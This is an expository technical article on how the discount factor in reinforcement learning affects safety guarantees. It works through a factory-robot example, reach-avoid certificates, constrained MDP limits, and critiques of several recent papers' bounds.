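# How the choice of discount factor affects safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

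## Discounting, hitting times and what a safety guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives after each action. Nearly all the standard algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Engineers also use these algorithms to assess whether a robot or a vehicle is safe. They set a reward for reaching a goal or a penalty for a crash, and treat the learned score as a measure of safety. Discounting affects this score because a later crash counts for less, even though it is still a safety failure. At γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps away has less than one per cent of the weight of a crash now.

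### Decision processes and value functions

The agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Following a policy from a state s produces a random sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from s under that policy.

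Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a factory floor to a dock without falling down a stairwell. We treat the whole floor as one state to keep the arithmetic simple. If the robot drives carefully, each step takes it to the dock with probability 0.009 and down the stairs with probability 0.001; otherwise it stays on the floor. If it drives fast, these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.04. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when it reaches the dock or falls.

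The value of careful driving then satisfies

V = γ × (0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.99 × V).

This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. With γ = 0.99, the solution is about 0.45. When the agent can choose between careful and fast driving, the right-hand side becomes the larger of the expressions for the two choices, and the solution is the value of the best policy.

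### Why γ stays below one

One reason to discount rewards is that it keeps their sum finite. If no single reward exceeds R, the discounted return cannot exceed R/(1−γ), however long the process runs.

The other reason is how the algorithms find the value function. They start from a guess, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. When γ is below one, this update is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one update. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess.

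At γ = 1 this can fail. Suppose the robot can also stand still. Without discounting, the value of standing still is V, so the Bellman equation includes the option V = V, and every number from 0.9 upwards solves it. An algorithm that starts from a guess of 1 stays at 1, which implies certain success, although the best the robot can achieve is 0.9. The correct solution is the smallest one. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on Markov decision processes, characterises undiscounted expected totals as least solutions in this way and obtains the probability of reaching a set of states as a special case. But simple iteration may not converge to the smallest solution. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) face the same problem in robotics in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. Their undiscounted equation for reaching a target safely is not a contraction, and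 they introduce γ to get one.

The discount factor γ can be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Later events then count for less because the imagined episode may end before they happen, not because they matter less. With a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, the episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

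### What the guarantees are about

Safety claims are about where a trajectory goes, and most depend on hitting times. The hitting time T of a set of states is the number of steps until the trajectory first enters the set, or infinity if it never does.

Safety claims for systems with randomness often concern the reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching the goal before entering the failure set. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies how to maximize it, with examples that include aircraft that must reach their destination without a collision and an investor who wants to reach a target level of wealth without first dropping below a baseline. Other guarantees bound only the probability of failure. Neither probability depends on when the event happens.

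When the dynamics are deterministic, a safety guarantee is usually a claim that a state belongs to a certain set. Hsu and colleagues define the safe set, which control theorists also call the viability kernel, as the states from which some choice of controls avoids failure forever. Their reach-avoid set contains the states from which some choice of controls reaches the target without failing first. Some safe states from which the target is reachable are outside this set, because the controller would have to fail on the way. The set also includes some states outside the safe set, from which the controller can reach the target before failing but cannot avoid failure forever.

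A safety certificate is a function whose value or sign at a state proves a claim of one of these kinds. The certificate is sound if no unsafe state passes it, and conservative if some safe states fail it. Unsoundness is the more serious fault because it can lead to injuries, whereas conservatism only wastes opportunities.

### The central identity

Pay 1 when the trajectory first enters the goal, pay nothing otherwise, and stop at the goal or at failure. On a run that reaches the goal safely after T steps, the discounted return has exactly one non-zero term, γ^T. On every other run it is zero. Taking the expectation gives

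V(s) = E[γ^T × 1(goal reached safely)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the event in the brackets happens and 0 if it does not. Chatterjee and colleagues derive this for very general state spaces. Since γ^T is never more than 1, the discounted value never exceeds the true reach-avoid probability. It equals that probability multiplied by the average of γ^T over the successful runs, and this second factor is the attenuation.

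A different reward scheme can give the same result. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the process stays at the target forever and collects 1 at every step. Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ, as the paper does for discounted payoffs generally, gives γ^T again, though the exponent may shift by one depending on where one starts counting. In a deterministic system, no averaging is needed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a value of this type to train a recovery policy for robots. The value is γ^N if the robot arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it does not.

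The imaginary clock is still running after T steps with probability γ^T, so the discounted value is the probability that the agent reaches the goal before it fails and before the clock ends the episode. It is a mistake to read this value as the probability that the agent reaches the goal before it fails, because that ignores the clock.

How much this matters depends on how long the task takes relative to the effective horizon. The table gives γ^T, the weight applied to an event that happens after T steps.

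| | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | about 10⁻²³ |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0066 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Discounting reduces the value of an event at the effective horizon to a little over a third. For an event at the end of a task to keep 95 per cent of its value, the effective horizon has to be about twenty times the length of the task, so a 500-step task needs γ of roughly 0.9999.

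When the hitting time is random, discounting has a smaller effect than the average hitting time suggests. The careful robot's successful trips take 100 steps on average, and 0.99^100 is 0.37, but the average of 0.99^T over those trips is 0.50. Early arrivals are barely discounted, which raises the average.

### The two directions of error

The identity holds for any set, including the failure set. If the payoff of 1 comes on entering failure at time T, the discounted value is E[γ^T × 1(failure)], which never exceeds the true probability of failure. The discounted value can therefore understate the risk of failure, whereas for a goal set the same inequality makes it a conservative estimate of the probability of success.

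| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: reaches the dock | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Careful: falls | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fast: reaches the dock | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Fast: falls | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Suppose the factory requires an 80 per cent chance of safe delivery. Careful driving meets this requirement, but its discounted score at γ = 0.99 is only 0.45, so an inspector using that score would reject it. This error is conservative, and certificates for reach-avoid probabilities are subject to it. Suppose instead that the factory allows a failure probability of at most 5 per cent. Careful driving fails twice as often as this, but its discounted failure score is 0.0497, so it passes. The discounted value is unsound here, which is the basic difficulty with limits on discounted costs.

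In the undiscounted column, the careful robot's chances of success and failure add up to 1. At γ = 0.99 they add up to about 0.5, and the missing half is the chance that the clock ends the episode first. If the designer uses one minus the discounted success probability as the bound on failure, these unfinished runs all count as failures, so the bound is safe, but at 0.55 it is not much use. Using the discounted failure probability as the bound instead counts all the unfinished runs as successes.

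A discounted failure value still limits how likely failure is in the near future. A failure within n steps contributes at least γ^n to the value, so the probability of failure within n steps is at most the value divided by γ^n. For the careful robot at γ = 0.99, this bound is 14 per cent over 100 steps, while the true probability is about 6 per cent. Over 500 steps the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

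Even if a discounted score never overstates the chance of success, the policy that maximises it may still be a poor one. At γ = 0.99, fast driving scores 0.54 and careful driving 0.45, so the agent learns to drive fast and falls down the stairs 40 per cent of the time instead of 10. The scores rank the two policies in the wrong order because discounting lowers the careful policy's score for being slow. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that maximising discounted success favours early arrival on the runs that succeed but takes no account of how soon the other runs fail.

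The order becomes correct once γ passes about 0.994. This is an example of a general result that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues trace to David Blackwell's 1962 work. In a finite decision process, some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent typically doesn't know. Even above the threshold, the score is lower than the true probability, as the column for 0.999 shows.

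### Where discounted reachability came from

Discounting was part of the theory of sequential decisions long before anyone used it for safety. Lloyd Shapley used it in his 1953 paper on stochastic games, in which two players' moves jointly determine the transition probabilities. As Gimbert and Zielonka recount, Shapley showed that discounted games have a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

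De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, applied the idea to formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks mathematically whether a system meets its specification. They argued that for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. They also claimed that discounted properties change only a little when the system changes a little, and that an algorithm can compute them to any desired precision.

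Suppose a machine that never fails is changed so that it fails with probability one in a million at each step. Its probability of ever failing jumps from 0 to 1, but its discounted failure value, at γ = 0.99, rises only from 0 to about 0.0001. This smoothness is the first benefit of discounting, and it helps an engineer whose model is only approximate, because a tiny modelling error no longer reverses the conclusion about safety. But since the machine is certain to fail eventually, 0.0001 is a very poor estimate of the probability that it ever will.

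*Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties*, the 2003 follow-up by de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, shows both directions of error. It defines a logic whose formulas take values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). "Eventually p" scores γ^k if p first becomes true at step k, so a late success scores close to 0, like a failure. "Always safe" scores 1 − γ^k if safety first breaks at step k, so at γ = 0.99 a system that breaks at step 500 scores 0.993, close to the score of one that never breaks. De Alfaro and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure of quality that rises the longer a system works well, even if it is bound to break eventually, and 0.993 is a reasonable score for that purpose.

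## Lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely

The discounted value of reaching a goal never exceeds the true reach-avoid probability, so a high enough value certifies that a safety requirement is met. If a robot must arrive safely with probability at least 0.9 and its discounted value is 0.92, it meets the requirement. A value of 0.3 leaves it unclear whether the robot meets the requirement, because the robot could be unreliable or merely slow. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning algorithm on this one-sided test and tries to make the test less conservative. Its motivating example is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker. The user sets a threshold p for the probability of success, and the vehicle should meet it while draining its battery as little as possible.

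### The indicator equation

For a fixed policy, Pan and colleagues give each state x a value v(x) that satisfies three conditions:

- v(x) = 1 if x is in the goal set
- v(x) = 0 if x is in the failure set
- v(x) = γ × E[v(x′)] at every other state, where x′ is the next state

The solution is the discounted success probability from the factory-floor example, E[γ^T × 1(goal reached safely)]. If v is at least p at the starting state, the policy reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

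Xue's *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) gives the equation and a converse. If the true probability from the starting state is strictly above p, then some γ below one gives a value of at least p. This holds because every γ^T rises towards one as γ does, which makes v rise towards the true probability and pass any lower threshold. The inequality must be strict. No γ below one can certify a policy at a threshold of 0.9 if it succeeds with probability exactly 0.9 and needs at least one step to do so, because its value is always below 0.9.

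Discounting does more here than help an algorithm converge. Xue replaces the equation with an inequality, which more functions satisfy. The function v must be bounded, at most 1 in the goal set, at most 0 outside the safe set, and at most γ × E[v(x′)] at every other state. Applying the last condition n times gives

v(x) ≤ E[γ^T × 1(success within n steps)] + γ^n × E[v(xₙ) × 1(run still going after n steps)].

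Because v is bounded, the second term shrinks to zero as n grows if γ < 1, leaving only the discounted success probability. At γ = 1 the second term may not vanish, so a certificate can satisfy the inequality while wrongly assigning a success probability of 1 to a robot that never moves. A discount factor below one rules out such false certificates but loosens the bound.

An upper bound on the probability of failure does not need discounting. Xue's condition for safety requires a nonnegative function v that is at least 1 outside the safe set and at least E[v(x′)] inside it. The same repeated substitution shows that v(x) is at least the probability of leaving the safe set within n steps plus a nonnegative remainder. Dropping the remainder shows that v(x) is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. Such a function exists if and only if the system meets the safety requirement.

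Reach-avoid probabilities don't need discounting either if every run is certain to end at the goal or in failure. A vehicle with a finite battery meets this requirement if its state includes the remaining charge and running flat counts as failure. For such systems, the undiscounted equation has a single bounded solution, the exact reach-avoid probability, and Xue derives a necessary and sufficient condition from it.

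The converse shows that a certificate exists but does not provide one, and it covers only a single starting state. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) describes an extension to sets of starting states, again with a strict gap between the true probability and the threshold. Its new result is that a continuous function suffices if the random disturbances do not concentrate on very small regions of the state space. A polynomial can approximate that function, and when the dynamics are also polynomial, semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for it. This approach needs a model of the system, whereas Pan and colleagues want to learn from trial runs in an environment whose dynamics the agent does not know.

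### A denser signal for learning

The indicator equation is hard to learn from because it contains no immediate reward outside the goal set, so the agent receives no information until it happens to reach the goal. If the agent is also penalized for using energy, it may learn to stay near the start. The algorithm also cannot simply learn γ together with v, because the equation still holds as γ falls towards zero, while v drops to zero everywhere outside the goal.

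Pan and colleagues therefore introduce two functions of the state and a positive constant M. The function g is −M in the goal set and positive elsewhere. The function h is M in the failure set and −M elsewhere. The new Bellman equation is

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ × E[V(x′)] } }.

Low values of V are good, so the equation is easier to read after dividing by −M, which gives a score W = −V/M where high values are good. If g never exceeds M, W is 1 in the goal set and −1 in the failure set. At every other state, W is the larger of γ × E[W(x′)] and the negative number −g(x)/M.

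The update is still a contraction. Multiplying by γ narrows the gap between two guesses, and taking the minimum with g(x) and then the maximum with h(x) cannot widen it, because g(x) and h(x) are the same for both guesses.

The main theorem is that the reach-avoid probability is at least W wherever W is positive. The floor is negative, so W equals γ × E[W(x′)] at any state where W is positive. Replacing every negative value of W with zero therefore gives a function that satisfies Xue's inequality, which implies the lower bound.

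The function g can vary with, for example, the distance to the goal. States with poor prospects then receive different scores depending on where they are, which gives the agent some guidance before its first success. Once W is positive at a state, g no longer has a direct effect there.

The new operator also loosens the bound for a reason unrelated to long tasks. It counts a failure as −1, whereas the indicator equation counted it as 0. The two driving styles from the factory floor show the effect.

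| | True probability of success | Indicator value v, γ = 0.99 | Score W, γ = 0.99 | Score W as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fast driving | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In this example, W approaches the probability of success minus the probability of failure as γ approaches 1. Raising γ therefore never certifies careful driving at a threshold of 0.85, even though its true probability of success is 0.9. So the converse, which holds for the indicator equation, fails for the max-min equation, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives only a sufficient condition. The penalty does improve the ranking here. At γ = 0.99, the indicator value ranks fast driving first, while W restores careful driving to first place.

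### Attenuation over a long task

Pan and colleagues attribute the weakness of their bound to attenuation. They approximate W as the reach-avoid probability multiplied by E[γ^T | success], the same factor by which the indicator value differs from the true probability. They say this attenuation is inherent to discounted formulations of long tasks and that tuning γ alone cannot eliminate it.

Suppose a vehicle reaches its dock safely with probability 0.95 and every success takes exactly 500 steps. The indicator bound is 0.95 × γ^500. At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.006, which is useless. At γ = 0.999 it is 0.58, and at γ = 0.9999 it is 0.904. To certify a threshold p, the designer needs γ ≥ (p/0.95)^(1/500).

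| Threshold p | Smallest γ that certifies it | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9987 | about 780 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.99989 | about 9,200 steps |
| 0.94 | 0.99998 | about 47,000 steps |

The claim that tuning γ cannot remove the problem, if read literally, conflicts with the converse in the same paper. For any threshold below 0.95, some γ below one is enough to certify this vehicle. The claim does hold in a weaker sense, because no γ below one raises the bound to 0.95 and no single γ works for every task. The required γ rises with the hitting time T, since the effective horizon has to be roughly T divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the threshold. A designer usually knows neither the true probability nor the hitting time before training.

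The obstacle is therefore that a large γ has drawbacks, including a greater effect of learning errors on the bound. The max-min equation has a further obstacle because its penalty for failure keeps W below the true probability however large γ becomes.

### The compensation factor

The remedy that Pan and colleagues propose is to estimate the attenuation and divide it out. They define a compensation factor

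φ(x) = E[γ^T | the run from x reaches the goal safely].

A neural network learns φ only from runs that reach the goal without failing. If such a run reaches the goal after T steps, each state it visited at an earlier time t becomes a training example with target γ^(T−t), the discount over the remaining steps. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and these targets, which moves the output at each state towards the average target over successful runs through that state.

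The estimated reach-avoid probability is then W(x)/φ(x). In the 500-step example at γ = 0.999, the indicator value is 0.576 and φ is 0.606, so their ratio is 0.95, which matches the true probability.

During training, the algorithm uses this ratio to divide the states into two groups. Where W is at least p × φ, it treats the threshold as met and aims mainly to reduce cost while keeping the probability of success high. If the update that lowers cost would also lower the score for reaching the goal, the algorithm removes the conflicting components from both the cost update and the goal update. At the remaining states, it aims only to raise W/φ, regardless of cost. It treats φ as a constant when computing policy updates.

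Pan and colleagues say that W/φ is not a certified bound. Their explanation relies on an approximation, but the reason is easier to see from the indicator value v, which is exactly φ times the reach-avoid probability. Dividing v by the exact φ would recover the true probability. Since W never exceeds v where W is positive, dividing W by the exact φ would give a valid lower bound there. For careful driving on the factory floor, that bound would be 0.80, because dividing by φ removes the attenuation but not the penalty for failure.

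The guarantee disappears because the algorithm has only an estimate of φ. If the estimate is too low, the ratio is too high and can exceed the true probability. A given error in φ distorts the ratio most when attenuation is strongest, which is also when the compensation factor is most needed. In the 500-step example at γ = 0.99, the exact φ is 0.0066. If the network returns 0.005, the estimated probability is 1.25. At γ = 0.999, an error of the same absolute size raises the estimate only from 0.950 to about 0.953.

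The estimate φ can be too low when the policy is learning to reach the goal faster. The algorithm's convergence proof requires φ to adapt more slowly than the policy, so φ still reflects recent, slower runs, and the ratio is too optimistic until φ catches up. The estimate can also be too low in states that few successful runs pass through, because the network has to extrapolate there.

Replacing φ with γ raised to the average arrival time would also be unsound. For careful driving, this gives 0.37 instead of the correct 0.50, and dividing the indicator value of 0.45 by 0.37 gives a probability of 1.22, which is impossible.

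Under standard conditions on the learning rates and the networks, the policy converges to a local optimum of an objective that contains the estimated φ. This convergence result does not restore the guarantee, because the final policy may still miss the threshold p.

### What the experiments show about φ

Pan and colleagues tested their algorithm, RAPCPO, on five simulated control tasks. PointGoal, FixedWing and Pendulum are deterministic. Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah, which involve legged robots, have 10 per cent Gaussian noise on the actions. The threshold was p = 0.5. RAPCPO used γ = 0.999, while the standard setting for the other methods was 0.99. Pan and colleagues report that the other methods did significantly worse at 0.999.

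An uncorrected bound can pass fairly easily under these settings. In the 500-step example, the indicator value at γ = 0.999 is 0.58, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 without φ. It would fall below the threshold only on tasks longer than about 640 steps, though the penalty for failure in the max-min equation would lower that limit.

The clearest comparison is between the two choices of equation in the table, which shows the share of runs that reached the goal with each. Both versions use the compensation factor and the same number of training iterations, so the difference between them comes from the denser learning signal.

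| Task | Indicator equation with φ | Max-min equation with φ |
|---|---|---|
| Safety HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% |
| Safety Hopper | 32% | 94% |
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% |

The indicator version missed the 50 per cent threshold on all four tasks, even with φ. Dividing by φ cannot help an agent that has seen too few successes to learn from, and φ is also trained on those successes.

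To isolate the effect of the compensation factor φ, Pan and colleagues trained policies with and without it, using the max-min equation in both cases. With φ, the policies achieved lower cumulative costs while the share of successful runs stayed sufficiently high. This fits the way the algorithm divides the states. Without φ, W is too small, so the algorithm classifies many adequate states as below the threshold and keeps increasing the probability of success there instead of saving energy. The experiments therefore indicate that most of the gain in reaching the goal came from the denser max-min equation, while the compensation factor reduced cost.

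In a separate test, Pan and colleagues used FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player has to cross ice without falling into a hole and the true reach-avoid probability is available for comparison. They found that including φ made the estimates much less conservative and closer to the truth. But this test used the indicator equation, for which an exact φ recovers the true probability by definition, so it shows only that the network can learn φ well enough in a small problem. The test did not cover W/φ, the estimate that guides training on the robots, and the paper does not report how often W/φ exceeded the true probability on the larger tasks.

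Comparisons with other algorithms favour RAPCPO, although they provide little evidence about φ in particular. With equal numbers of iterations, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78 per cent of PointGoal runs and 89 per cent of FixedWing runs, against 62 and 74 per cent for RC-PPO, an earlier reachability method designed for deterministic systems. It also had the lowest average cost on the four tasks for which the paper breaks down costs. On Safety Hopper, for example, its average cost was 43, against 57 for Sauté, a method that enforces a cost budget, and 65 for RC-PPO. The paper cautions that some of the other lower-cost algorithms saved energy by staying in safe places without finishing the task.

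The threshold p behaved more like a tuning parameter than a guaranteed success rate. On Safety Hopper, the robot hardly moved when p = 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply and the success rate barely improved. Pan and colleagues attribute success rates above the threshold to the way the algorithm combines its updates, which keeps raising the probability of success even where the threshold is already met.

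### Corrections that keep the guarantee

Two simpler methods, which Pan and colleagues do not consider, reduce the conservatism without giving up the guarantee. Both follow from elementary arguments.

One lower bound uses the shortest possible arrival time. Suppose the designer can prove that every successful run from a given state takes at least m steps. Then γ^T is at most γ^m on every successful run, so the discounted value is at most γ^m times the reach-avoid probability. Dividing the value by γ^m gives a lower bound on that probability. Unlike φ, m doesn't require an estimate of how the policy behaves. For a vehicle, m can be calculated from the distance to the goal and the top speed.

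Suppose the vehicle in the 500-step example cannot physically arrive in fewer than 400 steps. The corrected bound is then 0.86 at γ = 0.999, up from 0.58, and 0.35 at γ = 0.99, up from 0.006. It discounts only the 100 steps by which the actual arrival time exceeds the minimum. Certifying a probability of 0.9 now requires γ of about 0.9995, an effective horizon of about 1,850 steps, compared with 9,200 for the uncorrected bound.

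The bound on m must hold for every possible success, so the fastest arrival seen in a set of trial runs is not enough, since a faster one may not have occurred yet. The correction also does little for a policy that takes much longer than the minimum or whose arrival times vary widely. For example, careful driving on the factory floor can succeed in a single step, so m is 1 and the bound on the probability hardly changes. Dividing by γ^m also magnifies any error in the learned value, by a factor of about 56 for m = 400 at γ = 0.99.

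The other correction is to estimate the reach-avoid probability directly from the proportion of the runs used to train φ that succeed. A confidence interval then gives a lower bound. A simple way to calculate one is with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. If a fixed policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 independent runs from the same starting state, its true probability of success is at least 0.911, with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation does not use a discount factor. Counting runs that the simulator cuts off before they finish as failures keeps the bound valid.

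The policy must stay fixed during the runs, and an engineer who tests many versions and reports the best needs a stricter confidence level. High thresholds also take more data. For a policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, certifying a success probability of at least 0.94 by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 15,000 runs. The bound applies only to the starting state, or distribution of starting states, used in the runs, and to the simulator, not the physical robot.

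Counting cannot replace the learned value during training, because the algorithm needs a score at every state and a direction in which to improve the policy. After training, however, counting is a more direct way than W/φ to check whether the policy meets its threshold from a given starting point, and its probability of error is known.

### When the value only has to be positive

Attenuation is harmful because of the threshold p. Yun and colleagues train a recovery policy to bring a robot back to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. The policy is trained with a discounted value that they call the safe-arrival value. They prove that in a deterministic system, for every γ between 0 and 1, this value is positive at exactly the states from which the policy arrives safely. At γ = 0.99, a safe arrival after 500 steps scores only 0.0066, but a failure scores 0, so the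 two remain distinct.

By the same reasoning, the discounted value in a system with randomness is positive exactly where the probability of success is positive. This is a much weaker condition than a success probability of at least 0.9, since even a robot that succeeds once in a million attempts meets it.

Yun and colleagues use discounting to favour early arrival. Their robot must be able to return within a fixed time, and the policy that maximises the discounted value takes the fewest possible steps. Without discounting, all actions that keep a safe return possible are equally good, so a robot could keep choosing them forever and never arrive.

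A separate layer provides the safety guarantee, so the guarantee does not depend on how accurately the network learns this value. At each step, the layer simulates the recovery policy from the current state using a known model of the dynamics, then adjusts the robot's next action so that a safe return remains possible. In a test with a simulated drone flying loops under a ceiling, Yun and colleagues removed this layer from a trained policy, and the share of safe episodes fell to zero. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the drone followed its course 41 to 45 per cent less accurately than one trained with the layer.

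The learned recovery policy determines how freely the drone can fly. With this policy, the drone returned safely from states near the ceiling in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for a hand-designed controller. A poorly learned safe-arrival value would reduce the number of states from which the drone can recover, and so restrict where it may fly. But the layer would still keep the drone safe, as long as it starts from a state where recovery is possible and the model is accurate.

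## Limits on the discounted cost of failure

A designer can also let the agent maximise a reward of any kind and put a separate limit on failure. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second signal, the cost, to the ordinary decision process. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ δ,

where c_t is the cost at step t. To express safety, the designer charges 1 on the step at which the system fails and 0 on all other steps. If γ were 1, the expected total cost would equal the probability of failure, and δ would be the largest probability the designer accepts. With γ below one, it is only the discounted failure probability, so a policy can meet the limit while failing more often than δ, as careful driving did on the factory floor.

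This model is appealing largely because it makes computation easier. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, note that expected costs are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. A linear program can therefore find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known.

### What a limit of one per cent permits

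Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.0001 on every step. If a failure on the first step costs the full 1, the expected discounted cost is

0.0001 / (1 − γ × 0.9999),

which is 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. The machine meets a limit of δ = 0.01. Yet its probability of failing within 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 10,000 steps in 200 seconds.

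If a machine's risk of failure is the same at every step, the limit allows a failure probability of at most δ(1−γ)/(1−γδ) per step, which is close to δ(1−γ) when δ is small. The limit therefore roughly controls how often the machine fails per effective horizon. The table shows what δ = 0.01 permits.

| Discount factor | Largest failure probability per step | Probability of failure within 10,000 steps |
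|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00101 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.000101 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 0.0000101 | 9.6% |
| 0.9999 | 0.00000101 | 1.0% |

A constant risk is a fairly mild case because some failures come early and carry nearly full weight. Suppose instead that a robot earns more reward by running a motor hot, and that the motor always burns out at step 500. The discounted cost is 0.99^500 = 0.0066, so this policy also meets the limit of 0.01, although every run ends in failure. At γ = 0.99, an agent can satisfy this limit by postponing failure to step 459 or later instead of preventing it.

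### Safety up to a random horizon

The limit does guarantee something, and Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove exactly what. In their model, failure is permanent. A system that fails passes through one state, where it pays a cost of 1, and then stays in another state forever, where it pays nothing. Each run therefore pays at most once, and

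P(failure by step h) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_h].

The next step is to average both sides over all horizons h = 0, 1, 2, …, giving horizon h the weight (1−γ)γ^h. These weights add up to 1. The cost c_t appears in the sum for every horizon of at least t, and the weights of those horizons add up to γ^t. The average of the right-hand side is therefore E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], the discounted cost. Subtracting from 1 gives

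(1−γ) × Σ γ^h × P(safe through step h) = 1 − discounted cost.

So the discounted cost is at most δ exactly when the weighted average of the safety probabilities is at least 1 − δ. (The main text of the paper ends each horizon one step earlier than its proof does, which would change the cost by a factor of γ.)

These weights are the probabilities that the imaginary clock, whose running time has a geometric distribution, stops at each horizon. Limiting the discounted cost of failure to 0.01 therefore guarantees at least a 99 per cent chance of staying safe until the clock stops. At γ = 0.99, half of the weight falls on horizons below 69 steps, and only about one part in 23,000 falls on horizons of 1,000 steps or more. For a mission of fixed length n, the earlier bound of δ/γ^n on the probability of failure exceeds 1 once n reaches 459, so it no longer guarantees anything.

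The SAILR algorithm builds on this model and uses the same random horizon. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that looks too dangerous compared with the backup's action. The agent learns to avoid such actions, and the designer removes the backup after training. Wagener and colleagues, who developed SAILR, prove that the final policy's discounted failure cost exceeds the backup's by at most ε, the error of the learning algorithm. If the backup policy only delays failure, its discounted cost is low, and a final policy that is equally certain to fail at an equally late time still satisfies this bound.

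In a test on a simulated running robot, SAILR violated the safety constraint orders of magnitude less often during training than standard methods for constrained problems. The version that used a rule of thumb to decide when to intervene had no violations in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably did not meet the conditions of their theorem. The versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the backup.

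### From discounted cost to a fixed mission

Many robots have missions of known length, and their designers want to bound the probability of any violation during the mission. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to get such a bound from a discounted cost. Let N be the last step of the mission (the paper calls it T), and let U_t be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The cost is

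- 1 − δ/(N+1) at an unsafe step
- −δ/(N+1) at a safe step

and the expected discounted total must be at most zero. Each safe step earns a small credit. For δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, one unsafe step cancels the credit from about 20,000 safe ones at the same discount. Moving the credits to the other side turns the constraint into

E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δ/(N+1) × Σ γ^t.

The proof then takes three steps. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is E[Σ U_t]. This is the union bound. Next, γ^t is at least γ^N throughout the mission, so E[Σ U_t] is at most γ^(−N) × E[Σ γ^t U_t]. Finally, the constraint limits this last expectation. The result is

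P(any unsafe step) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1−γ^(N+1)) / ((N+1)(1−γ)γ^N).

At γ = 1, κ is 1 and the bound is exactly δ, a case that Mestres and colleagues credit to earlier work. When γ is below 1, the violation probability may exceed δ by up to δ(κ−1), which is at most δN(1−γ)/(2γ^N). They describe this excess as being of order δN(1−γ). That is accurate when N is well below the effective horizon, but it omits the γ^N in the denominator, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. For δ = 0.05, N = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, δN(1−γ) is 0.5, whereas κ is about 2,314 and the bound on the probability is 116. Because this bound is above 1, the constraint provides no guarantee over this mission.

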